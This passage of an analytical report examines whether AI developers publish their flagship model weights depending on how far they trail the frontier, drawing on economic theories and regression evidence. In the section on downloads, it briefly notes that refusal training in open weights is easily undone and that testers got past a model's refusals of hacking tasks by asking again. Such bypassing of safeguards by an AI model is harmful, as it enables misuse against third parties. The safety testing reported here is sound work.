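# Do AI developers' openness policies track their competitive standing?

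## What do openness and competitive standing mean, and how are they measured?

Companies that build large AI models make them available in different ways. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells access to its models but keeps them on computers that it or its partners control. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, sells access to its Kimi models and also publishes them as files that anyone can download and run. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells access to its best models and has given away some smaller ones.

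People explain these choices in two ways. One explanation is that developers give their models away when they are behind competitors and keep them closed when they are ahead. The other is that developers are open or closed because of a lasting conviction about how the technology should spread, regardless of their competitive position. The difference matters to businesses that build on free models and legislators who regulate them, because a policy that depends on competitive position will change when that position does. Testing these explanations requires definitions of openness and competitive position that can be applied to a particular model on a particular date.

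### What a download gives away

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the program uses to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers gradually adjust them to improve the outputs, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Amazon's Ergo model, published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives its download size as 626 gigabytes to 2.2 terabytes, depending on the precision of the weights. Few people own a machine that can run a model this large, so many users of published models rent them from hosting companies.

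An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, while a closed model is available only through services that its developer runs or licenses. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the practical difference in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Someone who has the weights can run the model without sending data to the developer and can train it further for a particular task. The developer cannot alter that copy, switch it off, monitor it for misuse, ban a user, or fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak. The downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

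A developer cannot undo a release. It may delete its own copy of the file, but other people's copies go on working, and their owners can pass them on. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, notes that the developer also cannot patch those copies or enforce safeguards on them. But a past release does not oblige a developer to publish its next model, which it can close without asking anyone. Openness is therefore a property of single releases, and a developer's "policy" is the pattern in a series of them. Old releases stay public after a change of policy, though they soon fall behind newer models.

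### Degrees of openness

Nobel and colleagues object to sorting AI systems into open and closed. They divide a system into eight components, including computing hardware, training data, source code, weights and the instructions that steer a deployed model, and argue that a developer can open or close each to a different degree. Their description is accurate, but a four-step scale of openness captures most of the variation between developers.

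At the most closed step, a developer offers only hosted access, through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). A developer can also limit hosted access to selected users, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

The next level of openness is releasing weights under a restrictive licence, which may forbid commercial use or set other conditions. The research group Epoch AI, which grades models by access, puts Meta's Llama 2 (2023) in this class. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. Permissive licences impose few or no conditions, and Epoch AI's examples include Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The most open releases also include the training data and code, so outsiders could in principle rebuild the model. Very few developers do this. Mozilla's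 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the full data recipe. It also describes one exception outside that group, a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and code of a national model.

The most important step here is from hosted access to downloadable weights, because it is irreversible and gives rivals a working copy of the developer's product. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) draws the line in much the same place, defining open-sourcing as making a model's architecture and weights freely available to study, modify and use. Licence terms are also worth recording, but they are secondary because they restrain only people who obey them.

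Whether a model counts as open can depend on when it is classified, because developers now often launch a model as a hosted service and publish its weights later. Mistral, the French developer, offered its Large 4 as a preview in early October 2026 and released the weights later that month. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way and published the weights on 4 November. Both models would have been classified as closed on launch day.

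### Flagships and smaller models

Many developers keep their best model closed and publish the weights of a less capable one. OpenAI provided the clearest example in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August and launched GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Google likewise sells access to its Gemini models and publishes the weights of a family of smaller models called Gemma.

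Counting releases would make both companies look fairly open. A better measure is whether a developer publishes its flagship, the most capable general model it offers at a given time, because that is the model it has the most to lose by publishing. The flagship is occasionally hard to identify. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of a model called Qwen3-235B and kept its larger Qwen3-Max closed. Epoch AI's capability estimates for the two are 145.8 and 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the closed model was the better one.

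### Four ways to be ahead

Competitive standing has no single measure either. The most common measure is capability on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Version 5, introduced on 27 October 2026, puts 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are secret.

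Capability rankings differ on which model is best. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx, a test built from specialist work in fields such as chip design and law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). On Arena, a website that ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week to 22 November and Fable 5.2 came seventh (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Whether a developer is first or third therefore means little, but the gap between these three companies and most others is larger and steadier.

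Revenue, use and rank within the home country or region are other measures of competitive standing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running above $65 billion a year by August 2026. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, described Mistral's flagship as the best model from outside the United States and China, although several Chinese open-weight models beat it. A European government that wants a European supplier may consider Mistral a leader despite its lower benchmark rank.

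DeepSeek shows how far the measures can come apart. On 3 August 2026 it became the most requested developer on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and ended a run of 51 weeks in first place for Google, according to Mozilla. Yet in late October DeepSeek's best model scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, 26 points behind the leader. DeepSeek led on use and followed, by a long way, on capability. (OpenRouter sees only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses everyone who goes straight to ChatGPT or Claude.)

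Capability is the most practical default measure of competitive standing because testers can measure it for almost any model soon after launch, while many developers are private companies that publish no accounts. Including revenue in the measure would also hide the possibility that a developer might close its models because it needs money.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best model on almost every general measure is closed. Researchers express how far other models trail as a lag, the time between the first model reaching a level of capability and a later model matching it. The measured lag depends on the test, what counts as a match, and the cutoff date.

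The newest estimate, dated 3 December, is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first equalled its score to when its weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which compares models across years. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier lags, measured at release, were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. There is no steady trend in these few figures. An estimate is of little use without its date, because the lag grows by a day every day until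 someone publishes a better open-weight model.

Epoch AI deals with that problem by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag averaged four months. This rule is lenient toward open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

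Open models trail closed ones by more when the tests are private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune more aggressively for public tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to its mostly private index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one went from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had promised its weights but not yet published them. The best model whose weights people could download that day trailed by 26 points.

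Estimates for particular skills also vary. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a different set of tests and estimated a lag of six to seven months. Three to seven months is a fair range for the general lag in 2026, but it is probably an underestimate because closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which outside tests cannot include.

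A lag of this kind shows that the frontier, meaning the best models available from anyone, is closed, but not why. Leaders may close their models because they lead. It is equally possible that the developers with the most money and computing power happen to be the ones that never wanted to publish.

### A claim that could turn out false

The hypothesis is that a developer becomes less likely to publish its flagship's weights as the flagship gets closer to the frontier, and more likely as it falls further behind. Standing means how far the flagship lags behind the frontier at launch. A flagship counts as open if anyone can download its weights within three months of launch, which allows for a hosted preview first.

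The test compares the same developer's releases at different times. A company that has always been ahead and closed could be acting on either conviction or competitive interest, as could one that has always been behind and open. Only developers whose standing has changed can help distinguish the two explanations. If their policies moved in the predicted direction no more often than in the opposite one, the hypothesis is false. The evidence for it would also be weaker if policies tended to change before standing did, since a cause should come before its effect.

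There is a bolder version, that no developer publishes its flagship while it leads. A single clear counterexample would refute it.

The table below shows where developers stood in early December 2026. Plain numbers are scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, from late October to 8 December. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places, and that tenth place required 51 points. Mistral's score comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, so it is less trustworthy than the other scores.

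All three leaders keep their flagships closed, as the bolder version requires. Among the followers, Amazon, Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of theirs, but Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, do not, so being behind is evidently not enough to make a developer open. The largest gap in the evidence is whether the newest Chinese flagships are open. MiniMax-M4 scores a point above Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet on 3 December Raschka still listed Kimi as the leading open-weight model, which suggests that MiniMax had not published M4's weights by then.

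| Developer | Flagship | Approximate standing | Weights public? | Source for standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65, first | No | Huxiu |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62, second in November | No; smaller gpt-oss models are | Artificial Analysis |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | No; smaller Gemma models are | Artificial Analysis |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder | 51 or lower; fourth in Arena's user votes | No release known; the weaker Muse Spark Open is public | IT之家 |
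| xAI (US) | Grok 4.7 | 51 or lower | No release known; an early Grok is public | Huxiu |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 177 days behind the frontier | Yes, under Amazon's own licence | Raschka |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | 25 | Yes | Le Fil IA |
| Public consortium (Switzerland) | Apertus | No comparable score | Yes, with data and code | None |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax-M4 | 47, twelfth | Not confirmed | Huxiu |
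| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Yes, since 4 November | Artificial Analysis |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.4 | 42 | Not confirmed; GLM-5.3 is public | Huxiu |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | 18th in Arena's ranking of AI agents | Not confirmed; Qwen3-Max was closed | IT之家 |

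## Why would a developer that is behind give its model away?

A developer that publishes its flagship model's weights helps its rivals and gives up some of the money it could have charged for access. Companies gave away valuable software before language models existed, and economists have studied why. Some of their explanations imply that openness is more attractive to a company that is behind, while others apply equally to a leader.

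### Older reasons for giving software away

The best-known explanation concerns complements, which are products that people use together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) used this idea to explain why large companies were paying people to write free software. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and cheap business software would bring it more consulting work. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, although the server business did badly and a later owner dropped it. *Laws of Tech* traces the idea to Shapiro and Varian's 1999 book *Information Rules*. AI models also have complements, including chips, cloud computing and advertising.

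A company that sells a complement to its model, such as cloud computing, gains from releasing the model if the release adds more to the complement's profits than the model would have earned as a closed product. Suppose that publishing a model would add $200 million a year to a company's cloud profits. The company should publish if selling access would have earned it $50 million, and keep the model closed if selling access would have earned it $2 billion. A model that trails its competitors usually earns less, so the same company has more reason to publish when it is behind. Leaders can own cloud businesses too, so the link between openness and standing comes from the profit a company gives up by publishing, not from the complement alone. This argument does little to explain why a start-up that sells only its models would release them.

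Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, lists several more motives from earlier research. A company may open its software to make it the standard, to show off its technical skill, or to learn from the people who use it. Firms that depend on a powerful supplier may build a free alternative together so they can stop paying that supplier. Firms shared technology in this way before software existed, as when ironmakers in Britain's Cleveland district freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces in the nineteenth century. Habibi notes that such episodes often involved small firms with little research money, whereas large technology companies have been central to open AI. Most of these motives apply only if people use the product. A model that is worse than one already available for free will not become a standard or attract much feedback, so a developer that is very far behind may lose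 its reason to publish.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines how publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas would affect the development of advanced AI. Bostrom writes that a company might publish to increase demand for complementary products it sells, or to attract talented researchers, who want to build a reputation and prefer employers that let them publish. Copying also takes time, so a company that publishes a new idea still keeps a temporary advantage.

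Bostrom was mainly interested in how openness affects the race between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, and the race becomes closer. Bostrom worried that a developer with a narrow lead could not pause for safety work without being overtaken. He set aside what individual developers gain from openness, but the same reasoning applies commercially, since a closer race erodes the leader's advantage and a follower has no such advantage to lose. Bostrom also considered a project that starts open and closes later, when the stakes are higher. Such a project would get the early benefits of openness, but its early openness would not be a credible promise to share later.

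*Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) presents a formal model of two companies that sell competing software, one of which has the better product. Each product consists of a core program and a set of extensions, and each company can open either part. Users improve whatever is open, but the other company can adopt it. When the quality gap is large and users contribute little, the stronger company keeps everything closed and the weaker one opens its extensions. The stronger company has nothing to gain from opening a part that its rival would immediately adopt, because that would make the two products more alike.

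When the products were close in quality, the result could reverse. If the better company chose first, it opened one part and the weaker company stayed closed, because two similar products would have forced both companies to cut prices. These results come from calculations with chosen parameter values, so they show only what can happen, but they suggest that a narrow lead and a wide one can have opposite effects.

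### A race in which only the gap counts

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, applied game theory directly to the AI race. In their game, each developer either opens its model or keeps it closed, and it ends up with a position, a number for how far its technology has advanced:

position = own gain from opening + gains from rivals' releases + baseline

A developer's own gain is what it gets back from outsiders when it opens its model, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that helps with hiring. It is zero if the developer stays closed. The gains from rivals' releases come from learning from, or building on, the models that others open. These gains can differ for every pair of companies, so a release may help one rival a lot and another hardly at all. The baseline is the position the developer would reach if nobody opened anything, which is its starting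 point plus the progress its own staff make.

Developers in this game do not value their position for its own sake. They want to be ahead of the best of the others:

payoff = own position − best rival's position

For the leader, the payoff is its lead over the runner-up. For everyone else it is a negative number, the distance to the leader.

Suppose that every developer is closed and one of them considers opening. If it stays closed, its payoff is its own baseline minus the highest baseline among its rivals. If it opens, its own position goes up by its own gain, and each rival's position goes up by whatever that rival learns from the release. Its payoff is then its baseline, plus its own gain, minus the highest position that any rival now has. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes the developer's baseline, which appears in both, and leaves a simple condition:

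opening pays if own gain ≥ rise in the best rival's position

The best rival after the release need not be the same company as before, because a release can lift one rival past another.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, start at 100, 80 and 60. If A opens its model, A gains 5 and B gains 15. If C opens its model, C also gains 5, but A gains only 1 and B gains 6.

| Who considers opening | Payoff if closed | Own position if open | Best rival if open | Payoff if open | Decision |
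|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 − 80 = 20 | 105 | B, at 95 | 10 | Stay closed |
| C | 60 − 100 = −40 | 65 | A, at 101 | −36 | Open |

A would halve its lead by opening. C would move 4 points closer to the front, because A learns almost nothing from C's release.

The example can also show what happens when all three developers respond to one another. Suppose that B would gain 5 by opening and would lift A by 3 and C by 10. The outcome with A closed and both B and C open is then stable. A stands at 104, B at 91 and C at 75, and none of them can improve its payoff by changing its own choice. This is roughly the pattern that the hypothesis predicts. Three developers are easy to check by hand, but Mladenovic and colleagues prove that finding out whether any stable outcome exists, other than everyone staying closed, is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large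 case.

In the example, C opens because its release is assumed to lift A by only 1 point. C's baseline dropped out of the calculation, so being weak is not in itself a reason to open. If C's release lifted A by 15 points, as A's release lifts B, opening would put C 50 points behind instead of 40, and it would stay closed. Mladenovic and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that a weak developer's release does little for the leaders, and their prediction about followers depends on that assumption.

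The assumption is plausible, since a company with a better model usually has less to learn from a worse one. But it can fail if the weaker developer has found something useful the leader lacks, such as a cheaper way to train. Outsiders would also presumably rather improve a good model than a mediocre one, so C's own gain might be much smaller than A's. If it were 0.5 instead of 5, C would lose more than it gained by opening, even though A still learned almost nothing. In the game, the gains from different releases are also independent of one another, which is unlikely if several open models compete for the same contributors.

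The payoff is also a narrow description of what companies want. When C opens, B gains 6 and C only 5, so C's payoff improves even though it falls further behind its nearest competitor. The payoff also takes no account of rivals coming up from behind. Suppose that B, at 80, could gain 5 by opening while lifting A by 1 and C by 30. B would end at 85 and C at 90, so B would drop from second place to third, yet its payoff would improve from −20 to −16. A company that competes with C for customers would be unlikely to make that choice. The payoff leaves out revenue too. The paper describes the race as winner-takes-all, but in such a race C would win nothing whether it finished 40 points behind or 36.

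A second version of the game allows partial opening, such as publishing the weights without the training data. In this version, even a leader whose lead would shrink under full opening may want to open partway. Suppose that full opening would add 5 points to A's score, 2 to B's and 42 to C's, and that half-opening would add half as much to each. At the halfway point A has 102.5 points and both rivals have 81, so A's lead has grown from 20 points to 21.5. If A opens further, C becomes its nearest rival and catches up quickly, and full opening would leave A only 3 points ahead.

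*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the players in this game choose openness while they are still developing the model. A real developer can finish its model, compare it with everyone else's, and then decide whether to release it openly.

### Faster growth or licensing income

Habibi's theory includes the money that the race game leaves out. It describes many software applications, some of which belong to one technology company that also has a language model at least as good as the best free one. The company can keep the model closed and charge the owners of the other applications for access. If it opens the model, it loses that income, but everyone who uses the model helps to improve it, which benefits the company's own applications.

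In this theory, a model improves in proportion to the computing power people devote to applying it. In Habibi's baseline case, each unit of computing power adds half a unit of quality, whether the company or an outsider uses it. Suppose the company's own applications use 10 units a year and everyone else's use 20. An open model would then gain 15 units of quality a year. A closed one would gain only 5, because outsiders who decline to pay for it would use the free alternative and improve that instead.

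The choice depends on the company's lead over the free alternative. If the lead is small, outsiders will pay little because they can get something almost as good for free, so the company gives up little by opening its model and gains faster growth. If the lead is large, the company can charge a lot. The value of opening doesn't depend on the free alternative, since everyone would switch to the better model once it was free. Habibi proves that if the two choices are equally valuable at some level of quality, the company opens any model below that level and closes any model above it. But there may be no such level, because if outsiders contribute little enough, the company stays closed even when its model is only slightly better than the free one.

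Opening a model is permanent, but a company that stays closed can reconsider in the next period. It may therefore open its model once the free alternative has nearly caught up. Until then, it charges less than the price that would bring in the most money immediately, because a higher price would push customers toward the free model, and their contributions would make that model a stronger competitor.

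In this theory, the company's size, meaning its share of the suitable applications, also matters. A company with very few applications earns its money mainly from licensing fees and gains little from a model that improves faster. One with a moderate share benefits across many of its own products, so it will publish even with a fairly large lead. A company that owns most of the applications already does most of the improving itself, so outsiders can add little. The largest lead at which a company would still publish therefore rises and then falls as size increases. Two developers with equally good models could make opposite choices because they differ in size, even if neither had any conviction about openness.

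Habibi also calculated what would happen if outsiders became worse at improving open models, with the quality they add per unit of computing power falling from 0.5 to 0.1. A company with a small lead lost, because it was going to publish its model and wanted the help. A company with a large lead gained, because the free alternative became a weaker competitor and it could charge more. If this is right, a developer that pulls ahead has a reason to close its own models, stop supporting open development in general, and perhaps lobby against it.

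Habibi studied whether publishing a model leads outsiders to do more work, using Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in February 2023. The study compared about 6,400 researchers who worked on language models with about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI, measuring their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Activity among the language-model researchers rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period, though the increase in publicly visible contributions was clear only among academics. LLaMA may not account for the whole rise, because the researchers' activity was already increasing somewhat before the release and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. The theory also depends on how much Meta got back from this activity, which the study did not measure.

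A developer that opens its model may get little back from users, because a business that downloads the weights can adapt them in private and send nothing to the developer. A developer that hosts its own model at least sees how people use it, although *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that large developers' contracts exclude much of their business customers' data from training. Habibi assumes that users of an open model improve it automatically and that outsiders who pay to use a closed model do not improve it at all, and both assumptions favour opening.

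Habibi's theory measures a lead against the best free model and includes no closed competitor, so distance from the frontier plays no direct part in it. Habibi also found in a regression that models with larger leads over the best free model were less likely to be open, but that finding is not about distance from the frontier either.

### Customers who find it hard to leave

Xu and colleagues find a more complicated pattern, in which openness first falls and then rises as a developer's advantage grows. Here, the advantage is a hold on customers. When a company builds an application on a particular AI model, its staff learn where that model fails and how to get good results from it. The more people use the application, the more the staff learn, and the cheaper further improvements become. Moving to another model would waste much of this experience. They call this the data flywheel effect.

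Their theory has two periods. In the first, an established developer with no competitor chooses a high or low licence fee and how open to make its model. A customer then builds an application on the model. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer invests more, people use the application more, and the developer earns more in fees. In the second period, a newcomer arrives with its own model, which is also cheaper to adapt because the newcomer has learned from whatever the established developer revealed.

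The second-period costs decide whether the customer stays. Adapting the newcomer's model costs a basic amount divided by (1 + the established developer's first-period openness). Adapting the established developer's model costs the same basic amount divided by (1 + flywheel strength × first-period use). Each developer also makes its own model fully open in the second period, when there are no later competitors to worry about, and both charge the low fee. Everything else cancels out, and the established developer keeps its customer if:

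flywheel strength × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

Openness affects both sides of the condition because it also increases use, as does a lower fee. The developer can either set its openness and fee to satisfy the condition, or give up on the second period and earn as much as possible in the first.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With those values, their formulas give the following choices:

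| Flywheel strength | Name of the strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes |

A developer with a weak hold on its customer could keep that customer only by being very secretive, which would sacrifice too much in the first period. It therefore opens fully, charges the high fee and accepts that it will lose the customer. With a stronger hold, keeping the customer for the second period becomes worthwhile, so the developer cuts its openness to the highest level at which the customer will still stay. With a very strong hold, it can cut its fee, build up use quickly and reveal a great deal without losing the customer.

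Xu and colleagues assume that all models are equally good, arguing that followers catch up with leaders quickly. That assumption was easier to accept in 2025 than it is now, when the best closed model is 19 points ahead of the leading open-weight one on the Intelligence Index. Because the theory leaves out differences in capability, it neither supports nor contradicts a link between capability and openness. But it implies that a developer with the best model and very loyal customers could have reasons to publish its model that the other theories miss.

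Openness in this theory also differs somewhat from publishing weights. A developer in the Harvest position is fully open and charges the high fee, which is hard to do when anyone can download the weights and run them without paying. A restrictive licence might let the developer charge customers who respect it, but under a permissive licence the developer would lose most of the first-period income that justifies the strategy. Openness rises sharply in the second period because the game ends there, whereas a developer that expects to keep competing still has later rivals to consider.

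The authors place Meta, which was then publishing its Llama models, in the Dominate group and OpenAI in the Defend group. They infer this from the companies' behaviour and do not measure how hard it was for customers to leave either company. If openness itself is the evidence that a company has a strong hold on its customers, the theory cannot be wrong about that company. Meta's behaviour would fit Habibi's explanation equally well, since Meta had many products that could use a better model.

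### Where the theories agree and differ

In all the theories, a developer weighs what it gains from a release against what it gives away, but the theories differ on what those gains and losses are.

| Theory | What being ahead means | What the developer gets back | What it gives away | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes | A better product than the one competitor | Improvements by users | A part its competitor can adopt | Weaker firms are generally more open; near parity, the stronger one may open |
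| Mladenovic and colleagues | A higher position than the best rival | Outside contributions and reputation | Help to rivals | Followers open if leaders learn little from them |
| Habibi | A better model than the best free one | Faster improvement, useful in its own products | Licensing income | Large leads close; medium-sized owners of applications are the most open |
| Xu and colleagues | Customers who find it costly to leave | More use, and so more fees | Help to a later competitor | Most closed at middling strength |

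*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses an even simpler trade-off, in which a developer gives up revenue to improve its reputation. This trade-off is also more attractive to a company with little revenue to lose.

Under most of the theories, a developer with a large lead in capability has some reason to stay closed. A follower has a reason to open only if leaders would learn little from the release, outsiders want the model, and the follower can use what outsiders contribute in return or has something else to sell. A follower that meets none of these conditions should stay closed, so the closed flagships of Meta and xAI do not refute the theories. But the theories are hard to test, because nobody has measured most of these factors for actual companies, and one can explain almost any release by assuming suitable values.

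Every developer in these games wants profit or a better place in the race, and none publishes on principle. A developer that did would look the same from outside as long as publishing also served its interests.

The theories also disagree about developers in the middle. A company whose new flagship scored 55 on the Intelligence Index would trail Anthropic by 10 points and lead the best open-weight model by 9. In the race game, it is a follower and should publish if Anthropic would learn little from the release. In Habibi's theory, its considerable lead over free alternatives is a reason to charge customers. A follower that overtakes the best open model should therefore become more inclined to keep its model closed, even if it is no nearer to the frontier. A study that records only the distance to the frontier would miss the reason.

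## Do the data show that models further ahead are released less openly?

Across developers, models that are further ahead are released less openly. Those with a large lead over the best open model are usually closed, both in the earliest data and among releases from 2025 and 2026. There is much less evidence on how a single developer's openness changes with its standing, and that evidence is mixed.

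### Habibi's regression

Habibi ran the most direct statistical test, using Stanford University's catalogue of AI releases. The test covered the 86 models that had a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The maximum score is 100, and random guessing earns about 25. For each model, Habibi recorded whether the developer had opened it and calculated its lead, which is its score minus that of the best open model already available. The lead is negative if the model scored lower.

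A regression finds the straight line that best fits such data:

chance of opening = constant + (coefficient × lead) + effects of other characteristics

Habibi estimated four versions, each with one more characteristic than the last. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best open model, per point | −0.011 (0.002) | −0.011 (0.003) | −0.010 (0.003) | −0.010 (0.003) |
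| The model's own score, per point | – | 0.000 (0.003) | 0.000 (0.003) | 0.000 (0.003) |
| For-profit developer | – | – | −0.138 (0.052) | −0.178 (0.060) |
| Google, Meta or Microsoft | – | – | – | 0.210 (0.094) |
| Share of variation explained | 31% | 31% | 34% | 37% |

A coefficient of −0.010 means that each extra point of lead is associated with a one-percentage-point lower chance of being open. For ten extra points, the chance is 10 to 11 percentage points lower, depending on the version. If a model that matched the best open one had a 60% chance of being open, a model 20 points ahead would have about a 40% chance.

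The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance between samples. A range of two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value about 95% of the time. In the fourth version, that range runs from −0.016 to −0.004, so a lead of ten points is associated with a fall of between 4 and 16 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

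The model's own score had no detectable effect once Habibi included the lead. The regression can separate the two because open models keep improving, so the same score may be a large lead one year and no lead the next. This suggests that developers close models because they are much better than what people can already download, not simply because they are good.

For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to open a model than universities and other non-profit organisations. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to do so than other companies, which made them about as likely as non-profits. Habibi takes the difference between companies as support for the theory that those with many applications gain more from openness. But the 21-point estimate has a range of 2 to 40 points and is based on only three companies. Google, one of the three, opened smaller models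 and kept its largest ones closed, so its open releases are weak evidence of how it treats a flagship model.

### Weak points in the evidence

Habibi acknowledges that many models in the catalogue had no MMLU score and that better models were more likely to have one. The missing scores could exaggerate the link between a model's lead and how closed it is. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and one of Habibi's sources was a leaderboard for open models, but a mediocre closed model may have no score unless its developer publishes one. The sample may therefore contain too few closed models with small leads.

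The standard errors are probably too small as well, because they are calculated as if the 86 models were independent, although many came from the same developers. Ten closed models from one company with a firm policy are weaker evidence than ten closed models from ten companies.

Habibi collected the paper's other data in January and February 2024, so the releases probably end around then, before DeepSeek released R1 and Meta closed its flagship model. Newer data from Epoch AI show much the same pattern. They cover releases up to May 2026 and list each model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index and its type of access. Since January 2025, all but one of the models that beat every earlier open-weight model by more than four points have been closed, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The exception, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025 and scored 139.9, almost seven points above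 DeepSeek-V3, the previous best open-weight model.

In the newer data, a large lead is a good sign that a model will be closed, but a small or negative lead is a poor guide to how openly it will be released. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max as a closed model in January 2025 although it scored six points below DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download. That May, Mistral did the same with Medium 3, which trailed by four points.

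*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses a different set of releases, scored by Arena's user votes, and also finds that open models tend to be further from the frontier when they come out, although the gap between the best open and closed models had narrowed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. According to a summary by Fudan University, only four of the 95 notable models the report counted for 2025 were fully open source. That figure greatly understates how many models people could download, because "fully open source" is a much stricter standard than public weights.

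Habibi measures standing against the best open model rather than the frontier. This choice has a limited effect because, on any given day, the best open model is a fixed distance behind the frontier, so a follower that gains a point on one also gains a point on the other. The two measures diverge only when the gap between open and closed models changes over time.

Keeping models closed could also cause large leads rather than result from them. Suppose the strongest developer improves its model by five points with each release. If it publishes every model, each new one leads the best open model, which is its own previous release, by only five points. If it stops publishing on principle and nobody else catches up, its leads grow to 10 and then 15 points. A regression would then link large leads to closed models, even though the decision to stop publishing came first and produced the large leads.

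### Comparing a developer with itself

The most serious problem is that Habibi's regression mixes differences between developers with changes in each developer's behaviour. Suppose one developer never releases its models openly, and its three models lead the best open model by 15, 20 and 25 points. Another always releases its models openly, and they have leads of −5, 0 and 5 points. A regression on all six models would find that ten extra points of lead go with a 43-percentage-point lower chance of open release, even though neither developer ever changed its policy.

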